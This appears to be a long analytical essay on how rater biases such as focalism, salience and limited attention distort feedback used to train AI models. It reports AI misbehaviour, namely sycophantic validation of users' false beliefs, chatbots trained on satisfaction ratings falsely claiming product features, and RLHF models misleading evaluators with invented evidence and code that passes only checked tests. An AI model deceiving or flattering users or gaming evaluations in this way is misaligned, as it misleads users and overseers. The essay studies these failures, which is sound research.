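In one of the best-known experiments, University of Virginia football fans overestimated how happy a win would make them. For *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) recruited 27 student fans about two months before a game. The students rated their current happiness from 1 to 9, then predicted their overall happiness on the days after a win and after a loss. Some, chosen at random, first planned the Monday after the game in an hour-by-hour "diary". The day after Virginia won, all the students rated their overall happiness again, before the questionnaire mentioned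 football. The table shows the average change from each group's original happiness.

| Group | Predicted change after a win | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 |

Students without the diary overestimated their happiness by about 1.6 points, and those with it by about 0.6. The group was so small that the difference between these two errors could be due to chance (p = 0.10). But the diary also made predictions more moderate in a larger study of 88 fans.

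Wilson and colleagues call the error focalism, which is the focusing illusion applied to a future event. When other fans listed what had been on their minds on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

A rater could make the same mistake with a clever business idea, imagining the launch but forgetting the months of invoicing around it. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve AI. Wilson and colleagues also describe another cause of the impact bias besides attention, which is that people underestimate how well they will cope with bad events.

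### Does the question create the error?

The question "In general, how happy will you feel?" is ambiguous to someone who has just imagined an election victory. It could mean their overall mood that week or their feelings when they think about the result. Levine and colleagues suspected that people predict their feelings about the result but later report their overall mood, because nobody has mentioned the election when they give the later rating. The two answers would then differ even if every prediction were accurate.

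They tested this on 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, some students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

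After Obama won, the accuracy of the students' predictions depended heavily on the wording. Students who reported their general happiness showed the usual bias. Obama's supporters had overestimated their happiness by about half a standard deviation, and McCain's supporters had underestimated theirs by 1.4 standard deviations. But among students who reported their feelings about the result, Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, and McCain's supporters felt about as they had expected.

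Students' predictions correlated at 0.89 with their later feelings about the result and at 0.30 with their later general happiness. Much of the first correlation probably reflects the obvious difference between the two camps, so it may overstate how well each student predicted their own reaction.

In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students the general question about a future election and then asked what they had taken it to mean. Between 75% and 81%, depending on how the options were phrased, said they thought it was about the election result. In another experiment, students predicted their general happiness after an exam. To clarify the question, the researchers first asked some of them separately how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their mood. This lowered predicted happiness after a surprisingly good grade from 8.44 to 7.38, without any diary of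 other activities.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They mainly criticized a meta-analysis that Levine and colleagues had published alongside the experiments, arguing that it left out studies with contrary results, used a faulty classification, merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some of the studies it included. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same when they made the exclusions and recodings Wilson and Gilbert recommended. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* takes no side and describes the impact bias as debated.

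Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, partly because of focalism. The dispute is about how much of the measured error comes from the questions, and whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event itself. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* gives some evidence that they do. Participants predicted stronger feelings about events than they had when they experienced those events in virtual reality, and a later question that omits the event can't easily explain this difference.

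The error may also grow with the stakes. In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, people predicted their feelings about small gains and losses of money fairly well, but overestimated those feelings more as the amounts grew. If this applies to AI ratings, raters' forecasts may be least reliable for the most important advice.

Developers who follow up on advice could create the mismatch that Levine and colleagues describe. Suppose users rate how much a career plan will help them, and three months later answer "How is work going?" Their answers may be less enthusiastic even if the plan was good, because work depends on many other things. To find out whether the early ratings were too high, developers have to ask about the plan both times.

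### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Raters more often have to predict whether something will work than how they will feel about it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such predictions by paying researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already scored as written proposals. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. All 43 were proposals for new ways of prompting language models.

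Each of 43 researchers received a random idea from their preferred topics, without learning who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

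| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up scoring lower on each. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance when each idea counts once. This is good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas on paper, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

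The researchers who worked on AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but careless work probably doesn't explain the result. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. Luck may explain some of it. If the 24 AI ideas happened to get generous first reviewers, their scores would tend to fall in any second review.

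Reviewers of the written proposals were too optimistic about the AI ideas partly because they didn't know how the projects would turn out, but that alone doesn't explain their error. They often assumed that the method would work, and one called a proposal solid "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. But the first reviewers knew just as little about how the human ideas would turn out, and their average forecast of effectiveness for those ideas was almost exactly right.

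A striking promise may have raised the ratings of some AI ideas. One idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but no human ideas did. However, the gap remained when Si and colleagues left out those six, so the promise of human evaluation explains little of it.

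The excitement scores are more suggestive. The AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them. Salience bias could produce this pattern if the exciting part of a proposal was easier to notice than its weaknesses. Persuasive writing that made ordinary methods sound promising could also produce it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving reviewers the same proposal with its boldest claim either in the opening line or deep in the methods, and checking whether the scores changed.

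### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge the benefit of an AI tool even after they have finished using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools.

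Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. On average, the developers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI. After the study they believed it had taken 80, but it had actually taken 119.

Nobody was trying to persuade these developers that they had saved time. The most likely explanation for their error is that they did each task only once, with or without AI, and had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Salience may have made the guess worse, since code that appears in seconds is more noticeable than the minutes spent checking it. Duration neglect could also have contributed. The overall figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, but they show that people can experience an outcome without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

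The slowdown result is out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

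Estimates from inside AI companies are higher still. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

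Developers may still overestimate their gains from AI, even though the gains are now real. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that it makes easy. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needs one. Someone who rates the tool by time saved will overestimate its value.

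The survey had no group working without AI, so it can't show how far these estimates were from the truth. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

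Some problems with AI-written code also appear after the developer has moved on to other work. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the software company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These are a vendor's observational data, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. They do illustrate why developers are poorly placed to rate the tool that wrote their code, because reviewers do some of the extra work and some bugs surface only later.

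### What users approve of at the time

Persuasion is a more likely explanation when people consult AI about their personal lives. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In some of these, Claude agreed that government agencies were persecuting the user. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user sent word for word.

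For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. The researchers then looked for signs in the text that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message and then writing "it wasn't me".

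The study compares different conversations, each with its own rating, and doesn't follow the same people over time, so this pattern doesn't establish that people approve of bad advice until they act on it. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify distorted actions, so low approval in that group is partly built into the definition.

The result for false beliefs is more informative. Most of these users kept believing what Claude had told them, so they had no reason to lower their rating. A follow-up survey would not help much, because a user who still believes in the conspiracy will still be grateful for the confirmation. In this case the developer needs to check whether the output was correct, rather than ask whether the user is satisfied later.

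Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with what they already suspected, which suggests persuasion and sycophancy more than salience. Some of its replies used striking, emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", but the researchers did not test whether the emphasis affected ratings. Users in distress may also have given high ratings for the support they received rather than for the claims.

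These conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the classifier labeled 0.076% as having a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Its labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. Rare cases can still matter if developers train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

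### Rating with hindsight

If early ratings depend on bad forecasts, one remedy is to show raters the result before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which does this without waiting for real results or exposing people to harm. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the rater sees this simulation before giving a hindsight rating.

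The argument for the method depends on distinguishing two kinds of value. Let s be the relevant facts about the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs, and let m be the customer's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. V(s, m) is the total value the customer can expect from the decisions they then make, with later rewards counting for less.

foresight value = sum over s of P_customer(s, given m) × V(s, m)

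hindsight value = sum over s of P_simulator(s) × V(s, m)

P_customer and P_simulator are the probabilities that the customer and the simulator assign to each possible set of facts after the conversation. The chatbot can affect what the customer does in both formulas. In the foresight formula, it can also change the probabilities, so it can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic. A false claim doesn't change the probabilities in the hindsight formula, because the simulator doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as evidence.

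Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and the simulator gives a particular television only a 10% chance of having 8K resolution. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K, the customer becomes 90% sure of it and buys.

| What the chatbot says | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
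|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | Buy | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| It probably doesn't have 8K | Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight value rewards the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. The chatbot saw a table of prices and features for three options, but the customer could not see most of this information and had to ask for it. The customer then bought one option or nothing. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid £500 when a suitable option was available for £400 scored 0.8.

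The researchers trained small Llama chatbots on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger Llama model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings, so no human rated anything during training. When the simulated customers gave immediate ratings, their satisfaction rose steadily over training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers found similar results for chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

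The training also affected answers outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50.

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the study counted a return as regret.

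| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate rating, although one served them far worse. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with the real value of their decision.

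This is direct evidence from people that immediate ratings can fail to identify bad advice. It isn't evidence of salience bias, because the customers had no way to check the hidden features. A customer who weighed every sentence perfectly would still have been persuaded by the false claim. With the contract letters, by contrast, a careful rater could find the notice clause.

### What hindsight ratings still miss

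Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less damage than a customer's, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says and so don't reward it for deceiving. But a simulator that repeats the same mistake will still train the chatbot to do the wrong thing. If it predicts that suppliers always accept a late notice, the polished letter will look harmless every time.

This is a particular risk when one model both writes the advice and simulates the result, because a model that missed the notice clause while writing the letter may miss it again while simulating the supplier's reply. The researchers avoided this problem in the shop because they had a table of correct answers, which doesn't exist for most advice.

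A single simulated outcome can also miss an uncommon loss. In the earlier example, only one owner in five would leave the letter until May and pay an extra £4,000. Suppose a rater sees one simulated owner, the same for both letters. Four times in five, the owner sends the letter promptly and nothing goes wrong, so the rater judges the letters by their text alone. If 60% of raters pick the polished letter in those cases, but all of them pick the plain one when they see the loss, the plain letter wins 52% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that puts it only 0.08 points ahead.

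The simulator could show ten owners instead of one. There would be an 89% chance that at least one of them pays the extra fee, and the plain letter would win about 94% of comparisons overall. But a rater who sees one alarming bill among the ten cases might give it too much weight, which would be a new form of salience bias. Reporting the average cost, £800 per owner, should reduce that risk while still counting the rare loss.

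Ratings given in hindsight can also leave out less visible benefits. To value a warning, for example, the rater has to see what would have happened without it. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. Customers whom the chatbot had steered away from a bad purchase never saw the loss it had prevented, and those it had steered away from a good purchase never learned that the purchase was good.

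Slow benefits are even harder to judge. A shopper can learn within minutes whether a television has the right resolution, but career advice or a change to a school curriculum may take years to show results, and many other things will affect them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long, complicated chains of events. The formula can also give distant benefits less weight. If each month's rewards count for 90% as much as those of the month before, a benefit that arrives after a year counts for 28% of its full value.

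Knowing the outcome of advice can distort people's judgement of it. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people thought a medical decision was better when the patient did well than when the patient did badly, even though the doctor had known the same things in both cases. A rater could similarly penalise a chatbot for sensible investment advice that lost money, or praise a reckless tip that made money. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in hindsight ratings of AI.

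Averaging over many simulated outcomes reduces the influence of luck, but it doesn't stop raters from thinking a mistake was easier to foresee than it was. Developers can limit this by having one rater see the outcome and judge how well it served the user, while another, who hasn't seen it, judges whether the advice was sound given the information the model had at the time.

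## What a reward model learns from biased ratings, and what training does with it

A developer who can't wait to see how advice turns out has to train on immediate ratings. Even if the reward model copies the raters' bias exactly, the language model can end up favouring striking answers far more often than the raters did.

### From 62% of votes to 99% of answers

Suppose each answer has a certain amount of usefulness and a certain amount of strikingness. Usefulness here means value under the chosen standard, so it already includes any real help that headings give the reader. Strikingness is how strongly the answer draws attention. A rater with salience bias chooses as if

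score = usefulness + b × strikingness

where b is the extra weight on strikingness. An unbiased rater has b = 0.

Suppose a quiet answer has usefulness 2.0 and strikingness 0, and a striking one has usefulness 1.5 and strikingness 1. If raters add b = 1 point per unit of strikingness, the quiet answer scores 2.0 and the striking one scores 2.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this half-point lead gives the striking answer 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, of the votes. Unbiased raters would have given 62% to the quiet answer.

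A reward model that learns this half-point lead predicts the raters' votes as well as any model can, so testing it on new votes from the same raters would not reveal the error.

Next, the developer trains the language model to maximise its average score minus t times its distance from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, and let p be the trained model's probability of giving the striking one. Training then maximises

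2.5p + 2.0(1 − p) − t × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The expression in square brackets is the usual measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total, which gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.5 / t

So training divides the score gap by t to get the new log odds. The table shows the result for several penalties.

| Penalty t | Chance of the striking answer | Average usefulness |
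|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.69 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.50 |

With t = 1, the trained model gives the striking answer exactly as often as raters chose it. With a weaker penalty, it gives that answer more often than raters did, because training aims for a high score rather than for matching how the votes split.

This amplification is useful when the ratings are sound. With b = 0, the same training would turn a 62% preference for the quiet answer into a 99% preference, and average usefulness would rise to almost 2.0.

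Training can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a strong one in the model's output. The length weight that LMSYS estimated from Chatbot Arena votes, 0.249, means that the longer of two otherwise equal answers gets 56% of the votes. If a reward model learned that preference, training with t = 0.1 would produce the longer answer 92% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting model, because training multiplies that model's odds of giving the striking answer. A model that gave it 10% of the time before training would give it 45% of the time after training at t = 0.25 and 94% at t = 0.1.

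These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates, and that the reward model learns exactly the raters' b. It could learn a larger one, since headings are easier to detect than a missing notice period. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that trained models relied on surface features in cases where most people did not.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

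A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose usefulness and strikingness are each normally distributed across answers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The usefulness of the chosen answer then follows in four steps.

1. The highest of 16 random draws from such a curve is 1.77 standard deviations above the average, so picking by usefulness alone would raise usefulness by 1.77.
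2. If r is the correlation between usefulness and strikingness, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + b² + 2br).
3. The covariance of usefulness with the score, which measures how closely they move together, is 1 + br.
4. The expected gain in usefulness is therefore 1.77 × (1 + br) / √(1 + b² + 2br).

With b = 1 and no correlation, the gain is 1.77 / √2 = 1.25. With b = 2 and a correlation of −0.6, it is 1.77 × (−0.2) / √2.6 = −0.22, so the chosen answer is less useful than one picked at random.

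| Extra weight b | Correlation −0.6 | No correlation | Correlation +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.77 | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| 1 | +0.79 | +1.25 | +1.58 |
| 2 | −0.22 | +0.79 | +1.43 |

If striking answers are no less useful than others, salience bias reduces the usefulness gained by selection but never turns it into a loss. Selection does harm only when strikingness and usefulness are negatively correlated and b is large enough (above 1.67 at a correlation of −0.6). Choosing from more answers then increases the harm, and the best-scoring of 100 answers would be 0.31 less useful than average.

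These values of b and r are invented. The correlation r probably differs between tasks, since a bold layout may accompany careful work in a programming tutorial but accompany padding in a letter. A developer could estimate r by having experts grade a few hundred outputs for usefulness and having other people grade how much each one stands out.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

So far the rater has given usefulness its full weight and added too much for strikingness. A rater can also give usefulness too little weight by failing to notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of this from rational inattention, an idea in economics that people ration their attention because gathering information takes effort. In Xing's simplified version,

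log odds of choosing A over B = default + a × (value of A − value of B)

Value here means value by considered judgement. The number a measures how strongly a real difference in value affects the choice through the rater's attention. It can vary from pair to pair, and when it is zero the choice carries no information about value. The default covers anything that shifts the choice regardless of value, such as position, format or salience. The biased rater in the earlier example has a = 1 and a default equal to b times the difference in strikingness.

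Xing presents the formula as motivated by the economic theory, not strictly derived from it. The formula's main use is to separate two kinds of near-tie.

| Pair | Difference in value | a | Log odds | Votes for the better letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters with slightly different greetings | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Two letters, only one with the notice warning | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

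The responses in the first pair are nearly equal in quality, while those in the second differ in a way that is hard to notice. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives both pairs the same small gap in score, although a mistake costs almost nothing in the first case and a year's fees in the second.

Collecting more votes on the second pair is an inefficient way to find the better letter. If raters noticed the warning fully (a = 1), a majority of three votes would be right 96% of the time. With a = 0.05, it would take about 1,080 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Xing proves that when attention is low, the information in each vote shrinks with the square of a, so halving attention quadruples the number of votes needed. A few careful ratings can therefore provide more information than many quick ones.

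Even a huge number of votes will give the wrong result if raters also lean toward the worse letter by default. Suppose the layout of the letter without the warning adds 0.2 to its log odds of being chosen. The letter with the warning then gets 47.5% of the votes, however many people vote.

### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Xing also shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking without any default. The example uses three unnamed items worth 2, 1 and 0, which we can illustrate with three contract letters: a plain letter with the warning (2), a polished letter without it (1) and a plain letter without it (0). Polish has some value here, and raters don't overvalue it when they see it, but they notice it more easily than they notice the warning.

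| Comparison | Difference in value | a | Votes for the better letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain with warning, against polished | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Plain with warning, against plain without | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Polished, against plain without | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority picks the better letter in all three comparisons. But if raters compare each pair 100 times, the plain letter with the warning wins 60 + 60 = 120 votes, and the polished letter wins 40 + 88 = 128. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their total wins, so it ranks the polished letter first. The fitted scores are 1.11 for the polished letter, 0.98 for the plain letter with the warning and 0 for the plain letter without it.

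The polished letter leads the better one because it easily beat a poor letter. Training would then enlarge this lead. If a starting model produced the top two letters equally often, training with t = 0.1 would make it produce the polished one more than three times as often as the better one.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If raters compared the top two letters with each other 50% more often than the other pairs, the plain letter with the warning would come first. So two developers could hire the same raters, show them the same letters and train on different rankings.

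Xing's example proves that such a reversal can happen but doesn't show how often it does. The proof covers competing answers to a single request. Real reward models learn from many requests and may train on each pair of answers only once, so the same effect would have to build up across similar answers.

### Why votes alone cannot separate value from attention

Xing proves that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot correct the scores by estimating a and the default from the votes. This is because, for any proposed values, there are defaults that make the formula match the votes exactly. For example, if 60% of raters choose the polished letter over the plain one with the warning (a log odds of 0.4), all three explanations in the table fit.

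| Explanation | Plain letter's advantage in value | a | Default towards polished letter | Log odds for polished letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The polished letter is better | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The letters are equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The plain letter is much better, but raters miss why | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A million more votes would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not rule out any of the three explanations. A larger reward model would not help either, because it would learn from the same votes. The developer needs other evidence, such as an expert's check of the contract or a record of what each rater read.

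Response times might provide some of it. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap each time. The same gap affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', which suggests *a* can vary widely between raters.

A single choice in this experiment gave almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question). The response time gave more, but only 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

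Response times may be less helpful for contract letters. A person judging two bars sees everything that matters and hesitates when the difference is small. A rater who never opens the contract may choose quickly, and the comparison would then look easy even if it was hard.

The experiment also recorded where people looked. When the true gap was the same, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. That is about as much as a full step in quality, and enough to raise the chance of choosing that bar from 50% to 71%. This is consistent with a default caused by attention, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it. The participants were also judging angles, not the merits of a text.

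### Loops in the Chatbot Arena votes

Uneven attention should leave one trace in the votes. If a single score for each item explains every comparison, the log odds around any loop must add up to zero:

(A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A) = 0

For the three letters the sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Margins can be inconsistent in this way even when the preferences don't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

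Xing looked for this pattern in 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 models. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Random variation alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more about eight times in a thousand.

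The excess is therefore probably real, but it is small. It also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

Xing estimated the largest excess for coding requests (8.1%, compared with 4.5% expected by chance), a smaller one for creative writing and none for mathematics. Xing considers this order suggestive because judging code takes more attention. But mathematical answers can also be hard to check, and none of the results for individual categories was statistically conclusive.

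Loops can also arise just from pooling different voters. Suppose half the voters judge three models consistently, scoring them 2, 0 and −2, and the other half guess. The first model then beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A single set of scores would require the first to beat the third 83% of the time, but it wins only 74% of the time.

Differences in taste could have a similar effect. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that users of the same site differ mainly in their preferences about style, including tone, length and formatting. Xing accepts that pooling could explain the loops and does not claim to have shown that attention caused them.

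Testing for loops would also miss the simplest form of salience bias. If every rater adds the same bonus for strikingness in every comparison, the bonuses cancel around a loop. The votes then fit a single set of scores perfectly, but those scores include the bias, so a reward model can pass the test and still prefer the wrong letter.

### An experiment that raised false approvals

Formulas can't establish whether training produces outputs that mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this on two tasks. After the models were trained, paid evaluators approved more of their answers, although no more of the answers were correct. In one task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote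 programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked, and could run it on their own test inputs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward was meant to stand in for a human verdict, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

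The table shows how often evaluators approved an output that was wrong.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24 percentage points on questions and 18 on programming, which the paper's summary gives as 24% and 18%. Relative to the starting rates, both increases were about 60%.

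Careless evaluation doesn't explain the rise in false approvals. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after training. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less.

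In the programming task, training improved only the parts of a program's behavior that evaluators checked. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, which made their errors harder to find by reading.

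### What a second look at the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that at least 86% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could only score how good an argument sounded.

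Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They blame the missing text for the original result, but the newer model or its reasoning must also account for some of the difference. When they reran the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward increased. It did not fall when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, though it was barely better than guessing. They did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain with the other reward model or rerun the programming task, where they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

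The original researchers replied to the critique in the version posted on the online forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in training software. They also said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices.

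Evaluators did approve more of the wrong outputs, and the critique doesn't change that. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such outputs. In Xing's terms, a reward model that isn't given the passage has a = 0 for correctness, so the experiment shows the extreme case, in which differences in correctness are completely hidden from it. The trained model often convinced people with invented quotations and statistics, which suggests persuasion more than salience.

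### The GPT-4o update

Two well-documented cases in deployed products date from April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Late on the 27th, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on the 28th it began restoring the previous version.

The update looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

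The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the update had added to training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a trial that counts those ratings shows an improvement. The trial was therefore poorly suited to catching an increase in flattery.

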